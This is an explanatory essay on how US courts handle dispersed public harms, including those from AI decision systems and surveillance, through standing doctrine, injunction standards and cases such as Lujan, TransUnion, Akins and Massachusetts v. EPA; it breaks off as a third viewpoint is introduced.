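# How courts weigh dispersed public safety harms against commercial and national security claims

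## What a court asks before it weighs public harm

In a lawsuit, one named party describes a loss and asks a judge to make another answer for it. Many harms to public safety do not fit that form. When a power plant emits a little more soot, or a bank's software turns away a few creditworthy customers in every hundred, the harm is dispersed across a great many people, each of whom bears a small or uncertain part of it. The other side usually has a claim that is easier to present in court, such as a cancelled contract, the cost of obeying a new rule, or a military exercise that would have to stop. Such a claim is concentrated, meaning that one identifiable party can document the loss or interest and can pay to litigate it. Artificial intelligence makes this mismatch more common because companies and agencies use it to make decisions about very large numbers of people, who seldom see how those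 decisions are made.

Before weighing a dispersed public harm against commercial or national security claims, federal judges in the United States take up several other questions, and any of them can remove the harm from the case. Suppose a federal agency that lends money to small farms buys an AI system to screen applications, and the system wrongly rejects one sound application in fifty. A farmer who receives a rejection letter sues.

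### May this plaintiff sue?

A plaintiff must first show that she is entitled to bring the dispute, a requirement called standing. Justice Antonin Scalia described standing as the answer to the question "What's it to you?" His majority opinion in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a dispute over endangered animals abroad, reproduced by Justia, put the test in its present form, which has three elements. The plaintiff needs an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, particular to her, and either actual or imminent. The injury must trace back to what the defendant did, and not to the independent choice of somebody outside the case. And it must be likely, not just conceivable, that a ruling in her favour would repair the injury. The plaintiff must prove every element, and she needs stronger proof as the case goes on. A general account of the injury may be enough at the outset,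 but later she must supply sworn evidence of specific facts.

The farmer clearly has standing, because the agency's system denied her a loan and a judge can order a new review of her file. Her neighbour, who has never applied for anything but dislikes the idea of machines judging farmers, has only a generalized grievance, a complaint shared with the whole public, which federal courts will not hear. According to Justia's *Substantial Interest*, an overview of the doctrine, the Supreme Court has found injury in harms that many people share, so long as the harm is concrete. If the system wrongly rejected five thousand farmers, all of them have standing. A farmer who plans to apply next spring and fears the one-in-fifty error is a harder case. He has at most a probabilistic injury, a raised chance of future harm, and the Court has described the likelihood it requires in several different ways.

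If newspapers report the errors and the agency cancels its contract, the company that sold the system has none of these difficulties, since it can show the judge the contract and the lost revenue. Challenges to regulation show a similar imbalance. In a unanimous opinion on an abortion drug, reproduced by FindLaw (2024), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that people whom a rule directly commands or forbids to act almost always have standing, while those who object to the government's light regulation of somebody else face a much harder task. In one of his examples, a federal agency raises a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour, and an emergency room doctor who expects more crash victims cannot sue. If the agency lowered the limit instead, a trucking company whose drivers had to slow down would have an ordinary case. In *Revisiting Standing Doctrine*, a report for the Brookings Institution,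 a research organisation in Washington, Anderson calls the result a systematic bias, because agencies generally regulate for the benefit of the people who find it harder to sue.

### Does the law give her a claim?

Even if the farmer has standing, she still has to point to a law that the agency broke and that lets her sue over the breach. A person can have a legal claim without standing, as happened in a 2021 Supreme Court case about TransUnion, a credit bureau. It had falsely flagged thousands of people's credit reports as matching a government list of alleged terrorists, drug traffickers and others under sanctions. A jury found that the bureau had wilfully broken the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. Yet only the people who could prove that the bureau had sent the false report to somebody else could sue in federal court, as EPIC's *Article III Standing* recounts. (EPIC, the Electronic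 Privacy Information Center, argued for the other outcome.) The rest had a claim under the Act but no injury that the justices recognised. Conversely, if a private lender used the screening system and no statute covered honest mistakes in lending, a rejected customer could show an injury but have no claim.

### Why state courts can differ

The limits on standing come from Article III of the Constitution, which extends the power of federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words as barring any suit in which the plaintiff has no personal stake, and Congress cannot lift a constitutional bar by statute. One reason for the rule is that two real adversaries will give a judge better arguments than a volunteer would. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, describes standing as a stake large enough to make the matter adversarial. The more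 important reason is the separation of powers, which limits judges to settling individual disputes and leaves policy to elected officials. This reading of Article III is newer than the text. Anderson finds that for most of American history there was little sense that the Constitution required a single set of rules about who may sue.

State courts take their authority from state constitutions, so Article III does not govern them even when they decide questions of federal law, as the Supreme Court recognised in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). A state may therefore hear cases that a federal court would dismiss for lack of standing. Illinois courts, for instance, had allowed suits over the breach of a statute without any concrete injury, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). But a state court can also arrive at a rule close to the federal one by interpreting a statute. Maatman, Zmick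 and Ryan (2025) report in *Illinois Supreme Court Imposes Stricter Standing Test For "No-Injury" Class Actions* that in November 2025 the court held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not authorise a consumer to sue unless the violation caused a concrete injury. That reading made concrete injury part of the legal claim.

### Should the court act before the case is over?

A lawsuit can take years, and the farmer may lose her land in one. She can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops conduct while a lawsuit is still being decided. The standard list of what she must show comes from Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion in a fight over the Navy's use of sonar, which Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) reproduces:

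1. She is likely to win the case in the end.
2. Without the order she is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which is harm that a later award of money could not make good.
3. The balance of equities tips her way. Here the judge compares what each side would suffer with the order and without it.
4. The order is in the public interest, a factor that brings in its effect on people outside the case.

The second item requires irreparable harm to be "likely". Lower courts had granted injunctions when such harm was merely possible, a standard Roberts rejected as too lenient. Public bodies do not get an easier test because they sue for many people. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that judges must apply the same four factors when the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for workers' organising rights, asks for an injunction under its own statute (SCOTUSblog, *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney*).

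The public interest factor is the only one on the list that plainly covers people who are not parties, but those people may not share in the relief. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the Supreme Court majority that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone. An order should give the plaintiffs complete relief, and outsiders benefit only incidentally. The farmer might therefore win a new review of her own file while the system went on judging everybody else's. The losing side can ask for a stay, which suspends a decision while a court reviews it. To get one, it must make a strong showing that it will win and that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

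### How closely will the judge examine an official's reasons?

When the defendant is an official, the judge must also decide how much of the official's account to take on trust. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute behind most suits against federal agencies, lets a judge strike down an arbitrary decision but not replace the agency's judgment with her own. In the farm-loan case, the agency would have to show that it considered the relevant evidence, including error rates, and had a sensible reason for using the system, but not that it made the best choice.

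Judges give officials even more room when the subject is a threat to the country, a practice called national security deference. In the sonar case, Roberts accepted senior officers' statements that the Navy needed realistic training. He added that military interests do not always prevail, but he did not consider that case close. The grounds for deference are weaker when the plaintiff can show pretext, meaning that the stated official reason hides the real one. Deference can help or hurt the public, because the government is sometimes the source of the dispersed harm, as with a secret surveillance programme, and sometimes claims to be protecting people from a company.

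### Why some harms bring no plaintiff

All of this assumes that somebody sues. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to act on interests their members share. Each member gets only a small share of the gain from her own effort, does all the work of any effort she makes, and benefits from what others do even if she does nothing. A small group or a single firm keeps most of what it wins, so it has reason to make the effort.

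The same arithmetic applies to lawsuits. Suppose a harm totals *H* dollars, spread evenly over *n* people, and a suit costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. The victims as a group gain from suing if *pH* is greater than *c*, but one victim suing for her own loss gains only if *pH/n* is greater than *c*. If a $50 million harm is spread over ten million people and a $2 million suit has a 50% chance of success, the group would spend $2 million for an expected $25 million, while a victim suing alone would spend the same amount for an expected $2.50. A company that bore the whole $50 million loss itself would have the same expected recovery as the group, so it would readily sue.

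Lawyers have ways around this. A class action lets a few plaintiffs represent everyone with a similar injury, and an association may sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. Anderson also points to the states, which often establish standing where private plaintiffs cannot. Pooling works when the stakes are small and the victims know they have been wronged. (Olson's own subject was mostly unions and lobbies, so his argument is awkward for anyone who would send the victims to Congress instead; they are badly organised there too.)

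Pooling does not help people who do not know they were harmed and may have no way to find out. Suppose the agency's system never rejects the farmer but puts her at the bottom of the pile, and the money runs out before anyone reaches her file. She concludes that she was unlucky, so she will not sue however low the legal fees are, and the courts do not appoint anyone to sue for her. Kavanaugh wrote, in the opinion available on FindLaw, that the Court has long rejected the "if not us, who?" argument as a basis for standing.

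### Four kinds of harm from AI

AI can harm the public in several ways that raise different problems in court, and arguments about "AI harm" in general tend to obscure those differences.

In some cases, such as the farm-loan case, a system misjudges a particular person. Her injury is concrete and hers alone, so she is close to an ideal plaintiff once she knows of it, but often she does not know.

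Injury from covert surveillance is harder to prove. If a police department runs face-recognition software over its street cameras and keeps a list of everyone who visits a certain mosque, being on the list may well be an injury. But a worshipper who suspects they are on it has to prove it, using evidence that the police hold.

A higher risk of accident or attack hurts nobody at first. Suppose a company releases an AI model that gives hackers somewhat better odds of shutting down a city's water supply. Every resident is slightly less safe, but no resident's injury is clearly imminent. If an attack comes, an independent criminal will have carried it out, which makes the residents' injuries harder to trace to the company.

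Fabricated recordings of candidates would harm shared institutions if they became so common that voters stopped believing genuine ones. That loss is real, but nearly everyone shares it, which is characteristic of a generalized grievance. Sometimes another plaintiff is better placed to sue. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the Supreme Court let a congressman challenge the rules for counting late mail ballots because a candidate's interest in a fair count differs in kind from the voters' general interest.

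One system can cause more than one of these harms, as when face-recognition software that records everybody also misidentifies a few people. The distinction still matters for remedies. With decision errors and surveillance, the usual obstacle is that people don't know they have suffered a definite wrong. Raised risks and damage to institutions may be widely known, but the harm isn't particular to any one person. Requiring companies and agencies to disclose more would therefore help the farmer and the worshipper a lot, but would do little for the city's water customers.

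People who agree on these points still disagree about what courts should do. Some think dispersed harms are a matter for elected officials, and that judges who tried to count them would be making policy without a mandate. Others think judges can already count these harms by using existing doctrine on risk, the public interest factor, and suits by states and associations. A third group argues that those rules apply only after someone notices an injury, so harms that nobody notices stay out of court however generously judges apply the law.

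## The view that dispersed harms belong to elected officials

People who want to keep dispersed harms out of court generally accept that the harms are real but doubt that judges are the right people to deal with them. Scalia (1983) made the best-known case for this view in *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element*, a lecture he gave as an appeals court judge. *What's Standing After Lujan* (Sunstein, 1992) links the lecture to the majority opinion Scalia wrote in *Lujan* nine years later, as a Supreme Court justice.

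Scalia argued that the majority can protect itself through elections, while an individual or a minority may need the courts. Standing, he wrote, roughly confines courts to their "traditional undemocratic role of protecting individuals and minorities". It keeps them from telling the other branches how to serve the majority, which he thought even less democratic. In his view, a person whom a law orders to do something can always sue, because the majority is imposing its will on him. Someone who complains that the government has failed to regulate somebody else has usually lost only what every other citizen has lost. If he minds more than his neighbours do, Scalia thought, that shows only that he considers the harm more serious, and he is free to persuade them.

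People whom a rule doesn't directly regulate can still sue on this account. If the federal workplace safety agency unlawfully excuses a factory from its rules, a worker there can sue because he is worse off than the rest of the public. But Scalia also argued that some injuries are so widely shared that Congress itself should not be able to authorise suits over them. His example was a 1973 case in which the Supreme Court let a group of law students challenge a railway freight surcharge. The students claimed that the surcharge would make recycled goods more expensive, so people would buy fewer of them and there would be more litter in the parks the students used. The Court had hinted that everyone who breathes the country's air could sue. Scalia thought that a government failure affecting everyone who breathes would surely get a fair hearing in ordinary politics.

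Scalia dismissed the more familiar justification for standing, that a personal stake makes for better argument. He pointed out that national civil rights organisations such as the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union are often the very best adversaries, yet the rule shuts them out unless they can find an injured individual. Sohn, who opposes the doctrine, makes much the same point in *Re-Thinking Standing Doctrine for the Common Good*. So the case for leaving dispersed harms to elected officials rests mainly on the separation of powers, and on whether politics performs the role Scalia assigned to it.

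### What the plaintiffs lacked

The rule against generalized grievances is older than Scalia's explanation of it. In 1921 Congress offered money to states that joined a programme to reduce deaths among mothers and infants. Massachusetts and a taxpayer named Frothingham each sued to stop the programme, arguing that Congress had invaded powers that belong to the states. As the Federal Judicial Center's *Frothingham v. Mellon* recounts, Justice George Sutherland, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, dismissed both suits. Massachusetts complained that it had to give up some of its authority or lose its share of the money, but it had suffered no injury because it was free to refuse the offer. Frothingham paid taxes, but she shared her interest in the Treasury with millions of others. Sutherland called that interest "comparatively minute and indeterminable", a phrase that could also describe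 dispersed harm.

HistoryNet also quotes his worry that if one taxpayer could bring such a case, every other taxpayer could do the same over any law that spends public money. The Supreme Court's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), the usual name for the pair of cases, requires a challenger to show a direct injury, not merely that he suffers "in some indefinite way in common with people generally".

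The justices did not apply this view consistently. In 1968 they let taxpayers challenge federal spending on religious schools, an exception they later narrowed. Murphy (2008), in *Abandoning Standing*, compares the Court's record on generalized grievances to ping-pong.

The rule had more force in *Lujan* (1992), because Congress had authorized the suit. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the Interior Department about projects that might threaten a listed species, and allows "any person" to sue over a violation. In 1986 the government announced that the duty to consult did not cover projects abroad. Conservation groups sued and put forward two of their members as the injured parties. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, Joyce Kelly had been to Egypt and hoped to see the Nile crocodile on a later trip. Amy Skilbred had been to Sri Lanka without seeing any of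 its endangered animals, and hoped to see elephants and leopards on a later trip. When a lawyer asked when she would return, she said she didn't know, because there was a civil war. Scalia held that "some day" intentions like these do not amount to an imminent injury. He and three other justices added that an order against the Interior Secretary might not help the women. The agencies that funded the projects were not parties to the case, and the one involved in the Sri Lankan project had provided less than a tenth of its funding.

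The groups' remaining argument was that Congress had authorized anyone to sue. Scalia, now writing for a majority, held that a statute could not turn the public's interest in lawful government into a private right belonging to everybody. The Constitution makes it the President's duty to see that the laws are carried out, and if Congress could let anyone sue over any breach, it could transfer that duty to the courts. He distinguished this from a mass fraud, where many people have suffered a concrete injury. The groups' problem was that they could not name anyone who had lost anything yet, not that too many people were affected.

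In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations who oppose abortion asked the Supreme Court to uphold their challenge to looser rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had relaxed the rules in 2016 and 2021, including by no longer enforcing a requirement that patients see a provider in person. The plaintiffs neither prescribed nor took the drug, so they needed another answer to the question "What's it to you?", which Justice Kavanaugh quoted from Scalia's lecture. The doctors said they might have to complete abortions in emergency rooms against their consciences, but federal law already let them refuse, and they could not name an occasion since 2000 when a hospital had made an objecting doctor take part. They also expected to lose time and money treating complications, which Kavanaugh found too speculative. He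 rejected the associations' argument that their spending on studies and petitions against the drug gave them standing, writing that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

### What judges are bad at

Why not let judges look after the majority as well, since they do so well by individuals? Scalia replied that there is no reason to believe "they will be any good at it". Judges come from a highly educated class, learn to value abstract principle above results, and never face an election. Those are good qualities in someone who protects a person from the public, and bad ones in someone who decides what the public needs. He expected such judges to enforce the prejudices of their own class. Strict enforcement of the environmental laws, he wrote, had pleased the classrooms of Cambridge and New Haven but not the factories of Detroit or the mines of West Virginia. (He did not say how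 it went down with people living downwind of the factories.)

Judges also learn about a risk mostly from what the two sides choose to file, and a technology usually has consequences that neither side has any reason to describe. In the mifepristone case, a single federal judge in Texas in effect ordered the drug off the market, 23 years after the FDA approved it, at the request of plaintiffs who did not use it. Higher courts suspended that order before the Supreme Court rejected the suit. Justice Kavanaugh observed that virtually all drugs have side effects, so the plaintiffs' theory would let almost any doctor challenge almost any approval.

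The same would happen if the city residents from the earlier example asked a judge to keep an AI model that helps hackers off the market. The residents would talk about the water supply, and the company would talk about lost sales. Neither would have much reason to mention a hospital that wants to use the model to find security flaws in its network before criminals do.

An amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, can fill part of this gap. The Supreme Court received dozens in the mifepristone case, including briefs from former FDA commissioners, drug companies and patients' groups. But those briefs reached the justices after the Texas judge had ruled, and briefs are not subject to cross-examination.

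But the argument from competence applies equally to suits its defenders allow. When a drug company challenges a stricter rule, the judge has the same education, relies on a similar record from two opposing sides, and is just as insulated from voters, yet the company can nearly always sue. Limited competence therefore cannot explain why the company can sue and its customers cannot. To explain that, the defenders need Scalia's claim that the company, unlike the public, is a minority in need of protection.

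### A second legislature

Defenders also worry about who would use looser rules. Scalia thought courts had become partners in making policy because activists could now get into court quickly, before enthusiasm for their campaign faded. He compared the full-time public interest law firm, then fairly new, to the full-time lobby in Congress.

Kavanaugh warned that if doctors could sue over lax drug rules, firefighters could sue over building codes and teachers in border states over immigration policy, until nearly every citizen could challenge nearly anything the government did. In a separate opinion in the same Supreme Court case, Justice Clarence Thomas went further. He doubted that associations should be able to sue for their members at all, since one injured member can allow a group with tens of millions of uninjured members to sue. If the Court barred such suits, people with small losses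 would lose one of the main ways to pool them.

Neither this complaint nor the objections to it are confined to one party. Anderson recalls that in December 2020, after the justices declined to hear Texas's challenge to the election results, Donald Trump protested that they cared only about standing. He also finds that progressives, who long criticised the doctrine, have become adept at using it against conservative lawsuits. Sohn would welcome suits from both sides. He responds to the objections by arguing that judges can dismiss weak cases quickly on their merits, and that limits on injunctions would prevent clashes with the executive more precisely than limits on who may sue. His second point is stronger since *Trump v. CASA*, because an ideological group has less to gain from a sympathetic judge who can no longer block a policy nationwide.

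Sohn also argues that *Lujan* is hard to reconcile with letting elected officials decide who looks after the public interest, because Congress had already voted to let any person sue. The ruling avoided a conflict with the President but put the justices in conflict with Congress. He adds that the first Congress allowed informers with no injury of their own to sue over offences such as liquor smuggling. Scalia had anticipated the objection about Congress's vote in his lecture. He wrote that legislators cannot make judicial overreach lawful by encouraging it, because the separation of powers also protects the executive from the other two branches acting together. That reading of the Constitution is coherent, but it is no longer an argument from democracy, since it sets aside what a majority in Congress voted for.

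### Harms that voters do not know about

The main objection to Scalia's premise that the majority can protect itself by voting is that people cannot vote on what they do not know about. Most of the government acts in his examples were public, such as a freight charge or the licence for a nuclear plant. But the farmer whose application sits at the bottom of the pile has no public announcement to react to.

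The hardest case for Scalia's side is *United States v. Richardson* (1974), because it relies on voters to discipline officials over spending that the officials can keep secret. A taxpayer wanted the government to publish what the Central Intelligence Agency spent, since the Constitution calls for a regular public account of federal money. The Supreme Court dismissed his case, holding that taxpayers may not use federal courts to air "generalized grievances". It took a similar line on secret surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Scalia accepted that *Richardson* left Congress and the executive to judge whether they were complying with the accounts clause.

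Knowing about a harm is also not always enough for a large group to protect itself through politics. Scalia cited with approval a 1944 decision that let milk producers challenge a federal milk marketing order. He criticised a then-recent decision that let milk consumers sue, because nearly everybody drinks milk and the democratic process should protect a group that large. Mancur Olson's argument about collective action suggests the opposite. Each consumer loses only a few cents on a carton, too little to make lobbying Congress worthwhile, while the order may decide whether a dairy farm survives. Producers can therefore be expected to do well in Congress, and Scalia's rules also let them go to court when they don't.

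Scalia conceded that democracy may not let the people's genuine desires take effect, "but those are not the premises under which our system operates". He also denied that leaving a law unenforced is always a failure. Officials had stopped enforcing many Sunday closing laws long before legislatures repealed them, and he thought a court that insisted on enforcement would have delayed a change that people wanted.

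Defenders also argue, more practically, that looser standing would not help people who are unaware of their injuries, because people cannot sue or vote over a harm they do not know about. Most of the new plaintiffs would be groups that already had lawyers and a cause, so the courts would become biased toward organised groups, as critics say legislatures are. By contrast, Congress and the executive can look for harm before anyone complains, for example by having an inspector test the farm-loan software. The justices in the 1944 milk case remarked that those branches have the staff and resources to examine how agencies work.

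Elected officials can also give citizens a right to information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for campaign finance records they believed a statute entitled them to see, although millions of other voters could have made the same complaint. Kavanaugh distinguished the mifepristone case from *Akins* partly because the associations had not pointed to any law requiring the FDA to give them information.

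This reply is persuasive about the limits of courts but less so about whether politicians will act. Someone has to push for the inspection or the disclosure law. The farmers who would benefit don't know they have a reason to, while the company that sells the software would certainly hear about the bill.

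## The view that existing doctrine can count dispersed harms

Some people who want courts to hear claims about dispersed harms think no new law is needed, because the Supreme Court has already held that a harm can be concrete even if millions of people share it. They rely mainly on three cases, in which the Court let five law students, six voters and a state bring complaints that many other people could have made.

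### Widely shared and still concrete

Students Challenging Regulatory Agency Procedures (SCRAP) brought *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), the freight surcharge case that Scalia later criticised. In December 1971 nearly all American railroads asked the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated freight rates, to let them add a 2.5% surcharge to almost every charge, worth about $246 million a year. The Commission could have suspended the surcharge for seven months while it investigated, but chose not to. The students argued that it should first have published an environmental impact statement, which a recent statute required for major federal actions.

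To show an injury, the students relied on a long chain of events linking higher freight rates to litter in the parks they used. They added that manufacturers using less scrap would take some of their raw materials from the Washington area. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had held that the Sierra Club lacked standing to challenge a ski resort in a California valley because the club claimed a special interest in conservation without saying that any of its members used the valley. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the Court, distinguished the students' case because they said they used the parks. If courts turned away injured people because many others were injured too, he wrote, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". He also refused to limit standing to people whom an agency had "significantly" affected, noting that the Court had already decided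 important questions in cases where a party had no more at stake than a $5 fine or a $1.50 poll tax.

SCRAP is weaker support than those passages suggest. The case had not gone beyond the written complaint, so Stewart took the chain of events as true and left the railroads free to disprove it later. The students also lost the order they had won in the lower court, because Congress had given only the Commission the power to suspend rates. In January 1973, while the appeal was pending, they had asked the lower court to block the permanent rate increases that followed. The judges thought the environmental danger too speculative, and noted that many railroads were in dire straits and could not easily recoup the $340 million a year at stake. Although the students had been allowed to sue, the judges gave more weight to the railroads' documented loss than to the dispersed environmental harm.

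The Supreme Court distinguished "widely shared" harms from "abstract" ones more carefully in *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998). Six voters wanted to see the donor lists and campaign-related spending of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group whose views they often opposed. Campaign finance law requires every "political committee" to publish such records, but the Federal Election Commission (FEC) decided that AIPAC was not one because electing candidates was not its major purpose. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, found that the voters had suffered an injury in fact because they could not get information that would help them judge candidates and that, as they read the statute, AIPAC had to publish.

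The FEC objected that every other voter lacked the same information. Breyer answered that when the Court had rejected generalized grievances, the harm had been abstract as well as widely shared, like the wish to see officials obey the law. The two often go together, but a defective product can concretely injure each of thousands of people. He accepted that people with a widely shared complaint may find it easier to use politics, but he thought this was a reason to be cautious about reading a statute to allow suits, not a constitutional bar.

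Breyer also addressed an objection that regulators often raise. Even if the FEC had agreed with the voters about the law, it might have used its discretion to leave AIPAC alone, so its legal mistake may not have harmed them. He reasoned that the voters were still entitled to a decision on the right legal ground, even though the agency, like a new jury after a mistrial, might reach the same result for a different reason. The voters did not get the records then, because the rules on spending directed at a group's own members were changing and the justices sent the case back to the FEC.

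In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court found that a harm as dispersed as global warming had injured a particular plaintiff. Nineteen private organisations had asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, and several states joined them in court after it refused. One appeals judge thought that global warming harmed humanity at large and that no plaintiff had shown an injury of its own. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, found that Massachusetts had, because it owned a substantial part of its own coast. Unchallenged affidavits put the rise in global sea level at 10 to 20 centimetres over the twentieth century, and the water was already taking land.

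The EPA also argued that new American cars contributed too little to the problem for its refusal to regulate them to matter. Stevens replied that agencies usually tackle large problems in small steps, so this argument would defeat most challenges to what they do. He added that this step was not especially small, since American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide. Massachusetts only had to show that a rule on cars would reduce the risk to some extent, not that it would stop the sea from rising. The state also faced an easier test on that point because Congress had expressly allowed challenges of this kind.

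If a company's AI model slightly improved hackers' chances of attacking a city's water supply, the company would probably argue, as the EPA did in Massachusetts v. EPA, that its own contribution was too small to matter because hackers have plenty of other tools. The residents could answer, as Justice Stevens did, that a small contribution to a harm can still be challenged in court. They would still need to show an injury as concrete as Massachusetts's loss of coastal land.

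### Who decides whether a risk is enough

The Supreme Court has sometimes required a future injury to be "certainly impending" and sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of one, and some scholars would set a numerical threshold. Bradley and Young (2024) argue in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* that courts should stop looking for a threshold, because Article III contains none and judges are badly placed to estimate the odds at the start of a lawsuit.

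The probability of an injury also depends on how one describes it. Suppose a thief copies a customer's bank details from a careless company. If the injury is an emptied account, it may never happen, but if it is exposure to fraud, or the money she has spent guarding against it, it has already happened. Article III does not tell a judge which description to use. Bradley and Young would therefore have the judge ask who is entitled to decide whether the risk suffices, which is usually whoever made the law under which the customer is suing. A physical injury or financial loss always counts, whatever the statute provides, while a citizen's interest in the proper application of the law never does, even if Congress passes a statute to protect it. Many harms between those extremes can count if a statute, a contract or judge-made law protects particular people against them. For instance, a risk might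 count because a seller promised in a warranty not to create it.

Once a plaintiff has plausibly alleged an injury that the law recognises, Bradley and Young would deal with any remaining uncertainty under other rules. These include ripeness, which allows a court to put off a dispute until the facts are clear enough to decide it, and the law of remedies. Their main example is Adolph Lyons, who said that Los Angeles police officers stopped him over a traffic offence and, without provocation, choked him until he passed out. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that he lacked standing to seek an order against chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Bradley and Young argue that someone with a live claim for damages over the past incident already has a real dispute with the city. They think what else he can get should depend on the ordinary rules for injunctions,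 under which a judge could ban the practice, restrict it, or only declare that it was illegal.

This moves the problem more than it solves it, since a judge who thinks a risk is remote can still refuse the injunction for that reason. But she would be ruling on only one remedy, usually with more evidence, and federal courts could still hear other cases on the subject.

Bradley and Young's proposal is also more cautious than it may sound. They accept the injury-in-fact requirement, and they defend a 2009 decision against environmental groups with hundreds of thousands of members who used the national forests. A new Forest Service rule was almost certain to affect some of those members, but nobody could say which ones. Bradley and Young agree with the Court that a judge needs to see how a policy affects an actual person.

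### May Congress create the injury?

Sunstein's *What's Standing After Lujan* goes much further, calling the idea of injury in fact "a large-scale conceptual mistake". Part of the argument is historical, and Sabasteanski's *Line of Best Fit* (2024) draws on it. English and early American courts asked whether the law gave the plaintiff a claim, and did not separately ask whether she had suffered a factual injury. The Supreme Court added that second question in 1970, apparently to make suing easier, but it became an obstacle when Congress began passing statutes that let any citizen sue.

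Sunstein also argued that identifying an injury always requires a legal judgment. For example, a café that loses customers to a better café has no claim, but a landowner can sue a trespasser who did no damage. If the law already determines which losses count, it is hard to see why Congress cannot add others. By this argument, the plaintiffs in *Lujan* should have had standing.

Justice Anthony Kennedy took a middle position in *Lujan*, writing that Congress may "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that courts would not otherwise recognise, provided it identifies the injury and connects that injury to the people it allows to sue. Stevens relied on that passage in the Supreme Court's climate decision.

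Since then the Court has moved away from Sunstein. It held in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) that Congress's view of what counts as an injury is instructive, but the harm must still be real. In *TransUnion* (2021) it added that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". An intangible harm must now have a close relationship to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised, though it need not match exactly. Congress can therefore let people sue over a misleading credit report, even if the old law of defamation covered only false statements, but it cannot turn something harmless into an injury by declaring it one.

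Lower courts disagree about how closely a harm must resemble a traditional wrong. Bradley and Young, who think some of these courts have read the TransUnion ruling too strictly, describe a 2022 decision against a debtor whose information had not become public and a 2023 decision against people whose driver's licence numbers a company had disclosed. In both cases, the judges found no traditional wrong that was similar enough. This approach makes it harder to sue over new uses of personal data, which are less likely to have an old equivalent.

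Sabasteanski is more hopeful about environmental suits. She points out that since *Lujan* those plaintiffs have had to show a personal loss, such as damage to a place they use, and that such losses resemble the nuisances and trespasses that landowners have long sued over. She would have judges ask whether the injury is of the same general kind as one the older law recognised, whether the reasons for limiting the older claim still apply, and what Congress intended. Her test would help a resident who breathes dirtier air far more than a voter who fears that faked recordings are destroying trust in elections.

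### How far the three cases reach

The voters in *Akins* relied on a statute that already required disclosure, while the taxpayer who wanted the CIA's accounts in *Richardson* relied only on a clause of the Constitution and lost. Scalia, dissenting in *Akins*, called the two cases "indistinguishable", but Breyer thought it mattered that Congress had set out to protect voters from this lack of information. On Breyer's reasoning, farmers could sue for the error rates of the loan-screening system if a statute entitled them to those figures, but probably not otherwise.

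People who hold this view do not regard the reliance on statutes as a defect. Legislatures create rights to information and courts enforce them, and *Akins* was not an isolated result, since the Supreme Court had earlier recognised the same kind of injury under statutes on housing and on federal advisory committees. A statute can also support suits that its drafters did not foresee. Congress need not have been thinking about scrap metal when it required environmental impact statements, but that requirement gave five students grounds to sue. This partly answers Olson's problem, because a scattered group that could never win a fight in Congress over a particular rule may be able to use a general statute passed years earlier, though it does not help people whose legislature never passed one.

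*Massachusetts v. EPA* has a different weakness, which is that its reasoning relied partly on the plaintiff being a state. Stevens wrote that Massachusetts was entitled to "special solicitude" and stressed that *Lujan* had involved private individuals. He reasoned that a state gives up powers when it joins the Union, so Massachusetts cannot invade Rhode Island to cut its emissions or negotiate a treaty with China. Private landowners never had such powers. Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, found no basis in precedent for treating states more leniently, and thought the predicted loss of land conjectural. Stevens also distinguished the state's failed challenge to the maternity programme in 1923. Massachusetts had then tried to protect its citizens from a federal statute, he said, whereas now it was asserting its own rights under one. Even states do not always have standing. In 2023 the Court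 let Missouri challenge the cancellation of student loans but did not let Texas challenge a federal policy on immigration enforcement.

The reply is that the state's standing depended in large part on its land. Stevens held that Massachusetts had alleged a particular injury "in its capacity as a landowner", which a private owner on the same coast could allege too. Also, only one of the parties seeking review needs standing, so the nineteen organisations could join Massachusetts without showing standing of their own. A dispersed public can therefore get a hearing if a single state is injured and willing to sue. I give the second point more weight, because nobody knows how Stevens would have ruled on a private owner suing alone.

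None of this helps people who cannot tell whether anything happened to them. Bradley and Young concede that people who merely suspect secret government surveillance will usually fail to establish standing. They expect the main checks on it to come from politics, from safeguards inside the programme, and from criminal trials in which prosecutors use the evidence. They treat this problem as peculiar to official secrecy because, they write, people who challenge a government policy ordinarily know whether an agency has applied it to them, or can find out by demanding documents early in the lawsuit. But the farmer whose application sits at the bottom of the pile cannot demand documents that way, because he has no lawsuit.

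## The view that existing doctrine misses harms nobody notices

The plaintiffs in *SCRAP*, *Akins* and *Massachusetts v. EPA* all knew what they were complaining about before they sued. People who hold the third view think existing doctrine has a structural gap, because courts wait for a complaint and some harms never lead to one because nobody notices them.

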